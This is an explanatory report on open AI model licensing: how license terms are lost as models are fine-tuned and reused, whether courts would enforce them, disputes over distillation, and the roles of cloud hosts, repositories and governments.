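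## What happens to license terms as models are adapted and reused

License drift is the loss or replacement of license terms as a model passes from one developer to the next. OpenAI knew which four institutions had agreed to its terms for GPT-2, but a pass-on clause depends on people the original developer does not know. If one of them fails to pass on the restrictions, later users may never learn about them. The audit of 500 popular models counted use policies at a single moment, so it could not detect drift, which requires following a model from one developer to another.

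### How researchers trace a license

A person who uploads a model to Hugging Face can fill in fields for its license, the model it started from and its training datasets. Researchers use these fields to link datasets to models and models to their derivatives. To find applications, they search GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for files that contain a model's name. The name might appear only in a comment, so they analyze the code and keep only programs that load the model. They then run ScanCode, a tool that compares a project's license files with a library of more than 32,000 license texts.

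Comparing hundreds of licenses one by one would be impractical, so researchers sort them into categories such as permissive licenses, copyleft licenses, and licenses written specifically for models, which include OpenRAIL and Llama's license.

This method shows which labels and license files people have published. It doesn't show how anyone uses an application, what a company has agreed to in private, or what its terms of service require. It also misses software that companies don't publish, and it depends on what uploaders disclose. Only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name a base model, and only 7.1% declare their training data.

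### From base model to fine-tuned model

In their study of nearly two million models, Laufer and colleagues compared licenses across 320,065 links between a parent model and a fine-tuned version. The license changed in about 15% of them, or roughly 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licenses toward permissive and copyleft ones. For example, when a fine-tuned version of one of Google's older Gemma models had a different license, the new license was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, despite Google's pass-on clause.

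Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, examined 908,449 models with known relatives and separated the ways of adapting a model.

| Method | Parents with no license label | Derivatives with no license label | Links where a permissive label replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Compression | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
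| Adapters | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |

The last column understates the problem for restricted models because it gives a share of all links, including those from permissive parents, which had no restrictive label to replace. Han and colleagues suggest that people who have spent money and private data on fine-tuning may wrongly believe they have made an independent model and can license it as they like. Adapters more often lose the label altogether. Since an adapter doesn't include the base model, its uploader may be less likely to think about that model's license, though many uploaders probably just leave the field blank.

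### From model to application

A research group at Queen's University in Ontario has produced the largest studies of the next step, from model to application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses records on 1.6 million models and about 140,000 GitHub projects. The researchers flagged a license conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 moves from a model to an application (35.5%), a total that includes moves from permissively licensed models. In nearly all of the flagged moves, a permissive license had replaced restrictive terms. Among moves from models with model-specific licenses, only 0.4% kept a license of that kind.

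*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examined 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application, and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared license. In the remaining 87,639 chains, applications kept model-specific licenses in 4.2% of moves from model to application. Permissive labels lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains that began with one. StarCoder, BigCode's model for writing code, comes with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications built on it that had a recognizable license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's license.

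The two studies sampled different sets of models, so the rates of 0.4% and 4.2% don't show that developers became more careful over time. In 2025 the group looked at models with more than 20 likes, whether or not they declared training data. The 2026 study included only chains that began with a dataset, which excluded most models. Developers who declare their data may handle licenses differently from those who don't, and so may the people who use their models.

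The two studies also probably counted differently. A GitHub project can contain several licenses, and the 2025 audit appears to have counted each one. The 2026 study counted a model's license as preserved if any of the application's licenses was in the same category. It also counted each application once for every dataset behind its model. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing sentences, lists 21 datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. It is labeled Apache 2.0, so it affects the figure for permissive licenses, but a restricted model with many datasets would distort the 4.2% figure in the same way.

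### Permissive terms get lost too

Developers often seem to neglect the conditions of permissive licenses too, so the 95.1% figure may not reflect a particular disregard for restrictive ones. Permissive licenses require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the license text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a February 2026 study by the same group (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues), checked 4,077 models labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). It found that 95.8% lacked the full license text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among permissively licensed applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both.

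The two sites' designs probably explain much of this gap. Hugging Face treats the license mainly as a field to fill in, while GitHub projects conventionally include a license file. Large organizations did no better than individuals. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, seven had both the license text and a copyright notice. A developer who omits the text may still have given permission, since anyone can look up the MIT license, but later users can't preserve a copyright notice that the developer never supplied.

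The researchers followed 2,104 links from models that did have complete files into applications. Only 121 of the applications, or 5.75%, included the model's notice. So applications nearly always keep the permissive label, but they include the required notice about as rarely as they keep a model-specific license. Most application developers seem to choose a permissive license for their own code by habit, and it matches the model's label by coincidence. In the 2025 audit, 91% of the licenses in applications were permissive.

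This weakens the idea that developers are rejecting use restrictions in particular, because they carry over very little of any license, even when doing so would only require adding one text file.

### A ban on medical advice

Suppose a company releases a language model under OpenRAIL-M, which bans using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. A programmer fine-tunes the model to explain technical writing in plain language, then uploads the new version without the required copy of OpenRAIL-M and selects Apache 2.0 in the license field. Apache is the obvious choice, since RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) found it on about 2.5 times as many projects as MIT, the next most common license.

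The ban no longer appears on the fine-tuned model's page. A start-up uses this version to build an application that explains blood tests to patients. Its founder checks the license, sees Apache 2.0 and publishes the application's code under MIT. The founder would have had to look up the base model and read its license too to discover the ban.

The restriction was lost when the programmer uploaded the fine-tuned model, before the start-up was involved. If the programmer had kept the OpenRAIL-M label, the founder would have had a fair chance of seeing the ban, but might still have ignored it and licensed the code under MIT. An auditor looking at GitHub would have seen the same MIT label whether the programmer had dropped the OpenRAIL-M label or the founder had ignored the ban. The label would also have been the same if the start-up had built an application the ban doesn't cover, such as one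 that explains tax forms.

Jewitt and colleagues give a real example in which the restriction disappeared only at the last step. The license for the language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct prohibits commercial use. The application ai-gradio uses this model but declares no license, so a company that adopted the application would see no warning about the restriction.

### Lost labels and broken terms

Developers may license their own code however they like, but an MIT license on that code does not change the license on the model it uses. Many applications name the model in a line of code instead of including its weights. When someone runs the program, their computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face, where the model's license is posted. The application's developer has not redistributed the weights, so a duty that applies to redistribution may never arise.

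*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of how language models represent truth, shows how the two licenses can coexist. Its release contains code and results from experiments on Llama, Gemma and other models, but no weights. According to the release, each model remains under its own terms, and anyone who distributes a derivative must check them.

The Queen's University group accepts that an application's code can have a different license from the model, but argues that the application must still include the model's terms. The audits would have counted an application with both licenses in its files as keeping the model's license, so they mostly measured how often applications lacked a copy of it. They did not distinguish applications that included the weights from those that only named a model. A company running an application as an online service might also put the model's restrictions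 in its terms of service, where the researchers did not look.

Much of the 35.5% depends on this point. Moves from a model-specific license to a permissive one made up 84.9% of the flagged cases, and without them the rate falls to about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues also checked the same links against two older sets of compatibility rules, which flagged 3.2% and 1.1%. The older rules hardly cover model licenses, so they surely miss some real conflicts. But 35.5% is best read as the rate of suspicious labels, and the rate of actual breaches could be much lower.

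For *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 60 apparent license conflicts to the projects concerned. Developers confirmed 11, denied nine and had not answered the other 40. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved MIT-licensed applications that used models under Llama 2 or OpenRAIL-type licenses. Nearly half of the developers who answered rejected the finding, although 20 answers are too few for a reliable rate and the researchers had chosen popular projects with problems that seemed fixable. The paper's headline figure, that 52% of chains contain a conflict, is even less reliable because it counts an MIT application using an Apache 2.0 model as a conflict.

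The relabeling rates of 8% and 15% for fine-tuned models are better evidence of broken terms than the much larger figures for applications. Someone who posts a fine-tuned Gemma model is distributing a derivative, so Google's pass-on clause plainly applies. An uploader who chose the wrong label could still have included Google's terms in a separate file, but most people who relabel a model probably don't.

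### How far the audits agree

Three of the five large audits come from the Queen's University group and use similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect all three. The two from 2026 cover only models with declared training data. Laufer and colleagues worked separately but studied fine-tuning rather than applications. Work by Han and colleagues independently supports Laufer's main finding, but no other team has produced a close equivalent of the survival rates for applications.

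Missing license labels are also a source of doubt. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, another team from Queen's University, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), trained software to predict a model's missing license from its tags and configuration file. This more than doubled the number of license chains they could trace, to 131,356, but the share of incompatible license patterns rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. Unlabeled models may therefore have much the same problems as labeled ones. The test is weak, though, because the software learned from labeled models and would tend to predict similar licenses for unlabeled ones.

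The categories are rough. Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the two-million-model study, point out that there has been no systematic way to decide when one license is more permissive than another. For example, a non-commercial license may allow any kind of research, while Llama's license allows most businesses to use the model but forbids certain purposes, so neither is simply more permissive than the other.

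### Automatic license checks

LicenseRec, from the Queen's University group, is one of several tools researchers have built to catch license drift. It compares an application's license with those of the models it uses and suggests alternatives. It found at least one compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts flagged between models and applications. Switching licenses is easy, but it can't make a commercial product comply with a model's non-commercial license. The developer would need a different model or separate permission.

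LiAgent, a tool by Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to extract what a license permits, forbids and requires. On 16 licenses written for AI, it scored up to 89% on a measure that penalizes both missed terms and false ones, compared with 81% for the best earlier tool.

Han and colleagues' system traces a restriction to its origin, which is particularly useful for merged models. One Llama merge listed three parents but had 19 ancestors. The system found restrictive terms from Meta's original Llama 3 and a ban on commercial use from another ancestor. A person would have had to open many pages to find these terms.

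Few uploaders will seek out such tools, so the checks would work better if they were built into the sites that host models. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licenses of a model's sources beside the model's own license and warn users when they conflict. They also propose using information the sites already hold to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models and datasets behind a product. Two standard formats for such lists exist, but no tool fills them in automatically.

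A license check would probably be most useful on the upload page for derivative models. Hugging Face can compare the new license with that of the declared base model and ask the uploader to explain any difference. This would catch honest mistakes, like the programmer's in the medical example. Someone trying to evade a license could leave the base model blank, although researchers are developing ways to infer what a model was derived from using its weights or behavior.

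Warnings on applications need more care. A check that flagged every MIT-licensed project using a Llama model would raise many false alarms, and developers would learn to ignore the warnings. The check should first determine whether the project includes the model's weights or only refers to the model by name.

Jewitt and colleagues also advise developers who need compliance to use contracts or restrict access to the model, since "a restrictive license is not enforcement." With an automatic warning, the start-up's founder could still have learned of the medical ban before anyone built the application, and might then have chosen a model without it and offered patients the same service.

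## Whether courts would enforce the terms

A developer that catches someone ignoring its terms can send them a letter, as Meta did to Heretic, but the letter has force only if a court might enforce the terms. No court appears to have decided a developer's claim that someone broke a model license. In 2024 Peter Henderson of Princeton University and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School found no developer that had sought damages or a court order under its terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* they argue that many such claims would fail.

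The argument is that a developer without copyright in its model's weights cannot control their use by withholding permission to copy them, so it must rely on users' contractual promises. Federal law may override those promises, and they cannot bind people who never made them.

### Copyright in model weights

US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in Thaler v. Perlmutter (Daily Journal, *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*). The US Copyright Office takes the same view of text and images generated from prompts, and compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to model weights, because a developer chooses the training data and method but an algorithm sets each of the billions of numbers.

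The Copyright Office registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese," an image made entirely with AI, after the applicant demonstrated control over where each piece of it went, and therefore over how the image looked. A developer would have only a weak argument that it exercises similar control when it filters data and adjusts the training, because it can't tell which weights will change, or by how much, when it adds medical textbooks to the training data.

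Weights may also be too functional for copyright, which doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation. Yet computer programs are functional too, and US courts have treated copying a program's machine code as infringement since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because they have no human-written original, whereas machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote.

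Developers could try to claim copyright in other elements of the model. Most don't own their training data, and collecting everything available on the web doesn't involve the creative selection that copyright in a compilation requires. They usually own the code they supply for running the model, but users can run the weights with other software. A developer could train a model to memorize text it owned and then claim that the weights contained a copy, but this would undercut its defense against authors who say the weights contain copies of their books.

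*World Map Copyright Cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) summarizes two European rulings on whether model weights contain copies of other people's work. The High Court in London found no evidence that Stability AI's image generator had stored Getty Images' photographs, so it ruled that the model was not an infringing copy. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because prompts could reproduce them. On the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter might have a better copyright claim over part of a model than the company that trained it.

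No US court has settled whether model weights can be copyrighted, so a developer might still win. Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA in 2023 did not test the question. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up on the notices as the model spread and recipients began to contest them. When someone contests a notice, the website can restore the material after about two weeks unless the sender has sued. To keep the material offline, Meta would have had to argue in court that it owned a copyright in LLaMA.

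### Conditions and promises

Even with a copyright, a developer can sue for infringement only over terms that are conditions of the permission to copy. Someone who breaks a condition loses that permission, so their copying infringes. If a term is only a promise, which lawyers call a covenant, the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

The leading case on open-source conditions is Jacobsen v. Katzer. Robert Jacobsen managed free software for controlling model trains, and Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files without the credits and notices the license required. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that these requirements were conditions of the license, so Jacobsen could claim copyright infringement even though the software cost nothing. Chae and colleagues cite the case to support the point that such a public license does not depend on the user's assent.

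Use restrictions are harder to treat as conditions. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), players of World of Warcraft used a program that played the game for them, which the game's terms prohibited. The appeals court for California and other western states held that this ban was a covenant, because it was unrelated to copying or any other right that copyright reserves to the owner. The court worried that an owner could otherwise turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by calling it a breach of a condition.

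A ban on medical advice is more like the ban on game-playing programs in MDY than the duty to keep notices in Jacobsen. BigCode's license explicitly makes compliance with its use restrictions a condition, but under MDY that wording may not be enough to make a violation copyright infringement. A pass-on clause has a better chance because it governs how people distribute the model, and distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

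### Agreement without a click

For a contract claim, the developer has to show that the user agreed to the terms. Someone who clicks "I Accept" before downloading a model from Meta has almost certainly done so. US courts have been more skeptical of terms that users never had to click to accept. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), people downloaded free software from a page that mentioned the license only below the download button, where they had to scroll to see it. The court held that they had not agreed to the license. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the court held that a link to the terms at the bottom of each page was not enough without something to draw the customer's attention to it.

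Henderson and Lemley still consider the American standard for enforcing a website's terms low. Most courts will enforce terms if the site links to them conspicuously and gives users reasonable notice. But the site's owner has to show that the terms covered the visit in question. In January 2024 a court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, because Bright Data could gather public information from Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

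Lost license labels are a legal problem as well as a practical one, because agreement to terms depends on notice of them. A person who downloads a fine-tuned Llama from a page that prominently displays Meta's terms may have agreed to them by downloading it. If the uploader has replaced those terms with Apache 2.0, the person has had no notice of Meta's terms and probably hasn't agreed to them.

### Federal preemption

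Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts," state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress chose to leave facts and ideas free to copy, and a state could undo that choice by letting companies control the copying.

Appeals courts disagree about whether a contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a buyer of a telephone directory on CD-ROM put the listings online, although the license in the box prohibited commercial use. The court assumed that the listings had no copyright and enforced the license anyway. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who made it, while copyright applies to everyone. A court that took this view could enforce a model license against a user who had accepted it, whether or not anyone owned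 a copyright in the weights.

Another appeals court took a narrower view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court dismissed the contract claim because it was in substance a copying claim. A developer without copyright in its weights would be in much the same position.

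Judge William Alsup went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a case about copying public posts from X, formerly Twitter. He concluded that X's terms would frustrate the purposes of copyright law, partly because they would override users' right to make fair use of the posts. He objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

A later ruling from the same federal district points the other way. Reddit sued Anthropic in state court over its use of Reddit's content, and the case moved to federal court. According to Parker, in *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*, the judge sent it back to state court after finding that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims for breach of contract, unfair competition and several other wrongs.

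Henderson and Lemley expect enforcement to depend on the term. Bans on competing with the developer are the most likely to fail. Promises to pay usually survive, so Moonshot's agreements with companies that host Kimi K3 should be fairly safe. A noncommercial license is harder to predict, because it resembles a demand for payment but can also shut out a rival no matter how much it offers to pay. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforced than bans on competition. A rule against impersonating people, for example, protects their privacy and has little to do with copying. However, a company has more to gain from suing a competitor than from suing an impersonator, which is a drawback of relying on licenses for safety.

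### Who is bound down the chain

Suppose developer A releases a model under a license that bans using it for medical advice and requires anyone who shares the model to include the same ban. B clicks to accept the license, fine-tunes the model and posts the new version without the ban. C downloads B's version without agreeing to any terms and builds a medical chatbot. D collects the chatbot's answers and trains a new model on them.

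B broke its contract with A. If A has copyright in the weights, B probably also infringed it by distributing an altered copy without the required terms. C would also have infringed if it had no permission to copy the weights. C's ignorance of the license might reduce the damages but would not excuse the copying. C could reply that A's license gives everyone permission, and that the medical ban is only a covenant C never accepted. That defense might work under MDY. Still, copyright would give A at least a claim worth bringing against C, which contract alone would not.

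D is in a stronger position even if copyright protects the weights. D has not copied them, and A almost certainly has no copyright in the chatbot's answers. D's model would be a derivative under a license as broad as OpenRAIL-M, but that definition matters only to people who need A's permission or have promised to follow A's terms, and D is in neither group.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, A can rely only on its contract with B. A would also struggle to prove a financial loss, because it gave the model away. A might have a claim against C if C had worked with B to get around the license, but an innocent C owes A nothing.

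| | If A has copyright in the weights | If A does not |
|---|---|---|
| B, who accepted the license | Liable for breach of contract and probably infringement | Liable for breach of contract, unless federal law overrides it |
| C, who downloaded B's version | Needs permission to copy, but may escape the medical ban | Owes A nothing |
| D, who trained on C's outputs | Probably owes A nothing | Owes A nothing |

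If B had put the medical ban in a contract with C, as the license required, C would have made its promise to B. Without copyright, A would have to persuade a court that the contract was meant to give A rights too. B could sue C, but B has no obvious reason to spend money protecting A's policy. To work well, a pass-on clause therefore needs either copyright or a contract that expressly lets the original developer enforce the terms.

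### Signed agreements

Many of these problems disappear when a developer signs an agreement with a named company. The company has clearly agreed to the terms, and the parties can fix the damages in advance. Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so his decision does not rule out enforcing agreements like those between developers and hosts.

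Parties to a signed license can still disagree about what it permits. The legal publisher Fastcase had licensed its case law database to the AI company Alexi for internal research only, according to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*. Fastcase sued in November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used the data to become a competitor. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Alexi maintained the agreement was never intended to keep the data out of its AI product. The same argument could arise over a model. For example, a university with a research-only license might reasonably disagree with the developer about whether a spin-off company's prototype counts as research.

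In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) argues that AI vendors already use contract clauses, including those about improvements, leftover rights and permitted uses, to get exclusive control that copyright law would not give them. McCabe calls the resulting assets "contractual derivatives." A fine-tuned model could belong to the vendor under such a contract even if the law did not consider it a derivative work. McCabe doubts that this is good policy and also raises the preemption problem. But the essay complicates Henderson and Lemley's account, because a company that has signed such a contract may give up control of what it builds without any court ruling on copyright in weights.

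### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished weights fit this description well. The protection can also reach people who never signed a contract with the developer, if they knew or should have known that someone had obtained the secret improperly. For example, a company that bought stolen weights from a developer's former employee could be liable.

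Developers that share weights privately therefore have good reason to require confidentiality as well as limits on use. If a university leaked the weights in breach of such an agreement, the developer could sue the university and probably anyone who had knowingly helped. But it would be hard to call the weights secret once thousands of strangers had downloaded them, and a developer that releases its weights openly gives up this protection from the start.

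Developers have few other legal tools against people who alter published models. Henderson and Lemley thought it unlikely that removing a model's refusals would violate the federal ban on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, was not circumvention under that law. Anti-hacking law also fits poorly, because the developer has already given the user the whole model.

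### China's ruling on a copied model

Chinese courts have protected a model without relying on copyright or a contract. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turned photographs into comic-style pictures. It sued the company Yiruike over a similar effect in the camera app B612. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin on March 31, 2025, under the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) notes that the court did not find copyright infringement. The court ruled against Yiruike for using the structure and parameters of Douyin's model without permission.

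The court presented the decision as a landmark at a news conference in 2026. According to China Daily, the court reasoned that the competitive advantage a company gains by training and refining a model is an interest worth protecting. That reasoning could help a developer against C, who never agreed to any terms. In the United States, by contrast, Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to preempt most unfair-competition claims over copying.

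Developers of open-weight models invite people to copy them, so a Chinese court applying the ruling to open weights would also have to decide whether breaking a license term made the copying unfair. Moonshot would have a plausible case against a rival host that ignored the terms for Kimi K3 and undercut Moonshot's prices. Its case would be much weaker against a hobbyist who broke a use restriction without competing with anyone. The ruling concerned copied parameters, so it doesn't settle whether a company may train on another model's answers.

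### Bans on training with a model's outputs

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have restricted it in their terms, and so did OpenAI in the terms that applied to Alpaca. Some open-weight licenses have also restricted it, including one for Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

These bans seem inconsistent with what the same companies say about ownership. OpenAI's terms assign any rights it has in an output to the user, so a customer may own an answer but be barred from training a rival model on it. The developers also defend training on other people's books and websites as fair use. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, illustrates the complaint of inconsistency with a cat that has reported another cat for fishing from the same pier.

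Apart from preemption, judges might refuse to enforce the bans because courts dislike contracts that keep people from competing. An owner that uses a copyright to suppress competition can also lose the ability to enforce that copyright. That happened in Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), where a software license had barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years. Courts would be more likely to enforce a ban in a signed contract between two companies, especially if it lasted only a few years and covered a narrow market.

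### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September it had made such accusations against seven Chinese laboratories. One Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026).

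Anthropic's critics reply that distillation is common practice. Elon Musk testified in a 2026 trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime's industry institute, calling Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder." Neither reply addresses the fake accounts, which are the strongest part of Anthropic's complaint.

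Contract law would give Anthropic a claim against whoever opened the accounts and accepted its terms, but the claim would be difficult to prove. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that a company must show who acted, which account they used, what they intended and what measurable harm they caused. The June figures average about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. Anthropic also alleges that some laboratories bought transcripts from resellers. A laboratory that did only that would, like D, be training on Claude's answers without having agreed to Anthropic's terms.

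Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft of a model. The laboratories didn't copy Anthropic's code or weights, and nobody owns a copyright in purely machine-generated answers. A trade secret claim is also difficult, since anyone with an account can get similar answers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out a theory more favorable to developers, in which the secret is everything the model has learned and the developer has kept it secret by selling only controlled access. The main obstacle is that trade secret law permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

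In July Sokhansanj conceded that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. Two months later Anthropic said that the large Alibaba operation had targeted Claude's chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. If the operators got reasoning that ordinary customers cannot see, Anthropic's trade secret claim would be considerably stronger.

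Anti-hacking law offers a more promising route. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access, so breaking terms of service is generally not enough to violate it. But returning under a false identity after Anthropic closes an account may count as evading an access restriction. Sokhansanj cites United States v. Cuomo, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials to extract records from a public website. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, which would be unlawful whatever its terms said.

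None of this would help Moonshot or Alibaba enforce terms on their own open-weight models, because people can run downloaded weights without an account. Databricks forbids customers to use outputs from Moonshot's Kimi to build competing models, while Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using Claude's outputs to build its own models.

American developers have their own reasons to avoid a test case. If Anthropic persuaded a court that website terms could restrict training, Reddit could cite the decision against Anthropic. Henderson and Lemley think these developers may benefit more from weak terms on other people's data than from strong terms on their own outputs.

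### Deterrence without a lawsuit

Terms can still change behavior when nobody sues. Henderson and Lemley cite legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should honor contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Companies also want to avoid the cost of a long case. Cooley tells clients that the license is the first legal issue to examine when considering an open-weight model, and advises them to check the licensing history of any version they get from a third party. A business that follows this advice might reject a fine-tuned model because of a restriction that no court would have applied to it.

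ByteDance may be an example of a company showing restraint without a lawsuit. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. The ban came years before the United States threatened sanctions over distillation. The rivals' terms may not have been the reason, since a company may also want its researchers to learn to build models independently.

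License terms mainly deter people with something to lose. Henderson and Lemley worry that restrictive terms discourage honest safety research while doing little to stop abusers. Stable Diffusion's terms prohibited harassment, yet people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent, and its developers did not take them to court. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued operators of websites that offered such images, made with altered open models. The city sued under California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not need to show that anyone had agreed to a model's license.

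## Cloud hosts and governments as enforcers

San Francisco's city attorney could sue the operators of the image websites because they ran businesses with names and addresses. Cloud companies that host large open-weight models are just as easy to find. A government can regulate these companies even when the model's developer has no valid legal claim or doesn't want to bring one.

### Why a model's size matters

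Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each, so Moonshot has already done nearly all of the compression that let Gerganov run LLaMA on a MacBook. Just holding the weights in memory takes six of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Few people will buy that much hardware, so most will use K3 through a host.

Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B would take up about 17 gigabytes at the same number of bits per weight, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. The laptop's owner can run it offline without Meta or any host knowing.

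A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that companies providing access to models are often the best positioned to act. The Washington research group CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to set security-testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, and to assess each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Seven companies were selling access to Moonshot's K3 on the day its weights came out, so an assessment that started that day would have come too late for them. But testers could have started 11 days earlier, when Moonshot opened its own K3 service.

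Renting out bare servers is harder to police than selling access to a model, because the host generally doesn't see what a customer runs. In a joint report with a select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A criminal group could pay that. Governments can also regulate chip rental. In November 2026, the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Those rules are meant to keep the chips from China, so they would do little to stop an American customer from running an altered model.

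A model's size may protect against misuse only for a while. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA overtook GPT-3 less than three years after GPT-3's release. If small models keep catching up at a similar rate, a model that runs on a laptop will eventually do some of what K3 can do today.

### Gating and removal by repositories

People usually get the weights from a repository such as Hugging Face, which lets developers gate a model so that visitors must log in, share their contact details and accept any terms before downloading it. The developer can approve everyone automatically or review each request. Gating gives the developer a record of who accepted the license, which would help with a contract claim, but people can often get access with a false name and a new email address.

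Repositories can also remove models. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive 4chan message board.

When one site removes a model, users can repost it on another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model repository Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. An American order to take down K3 would probably have a similar result, because Chinese developers can also post models on ModelScope, Alibaba's repository. Downloading K3 from there would take about a day and a half on a 100-megabit connection, which would discourage a curious student but not a company.

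### Published information and commercial contracts

Before K3, an American company could download a Chinese open-weight model, host it and sell access without dealing with its developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specializes in export and transaction controls, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit this. According to Interconnected, he suggests that a download could count as an exempt transfer of information rather than a service or other transaction the government may control.

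Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, called for a more systematic American framework covering Chinese software and connected devices. Harrell's doubt about open weights concerns what existing law allows, not whether Chinese technology should be regulated.

The main law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Congress exempted "information or informational materials" so that sanctions would not stop Americans from importing books and films. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's ban on downloading TikTok. Published weights may also qualify, though the comparison with books is awkward because people cannot read weights and mainly use them to run a machine.

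Interconnected explains that K3's license weakens this defense for hosts. A host above the revenue threshold needs a contract with Moonshot, which is clearly a transaction. If the government put Moonshot on a list of companies that Americans may not do business with, the host could not sign. The Commerce Department could also use its rule on information and communications technology (ICTS), which lets it block transactions with companies tied to foreign adversaries when it finds a national security risk.

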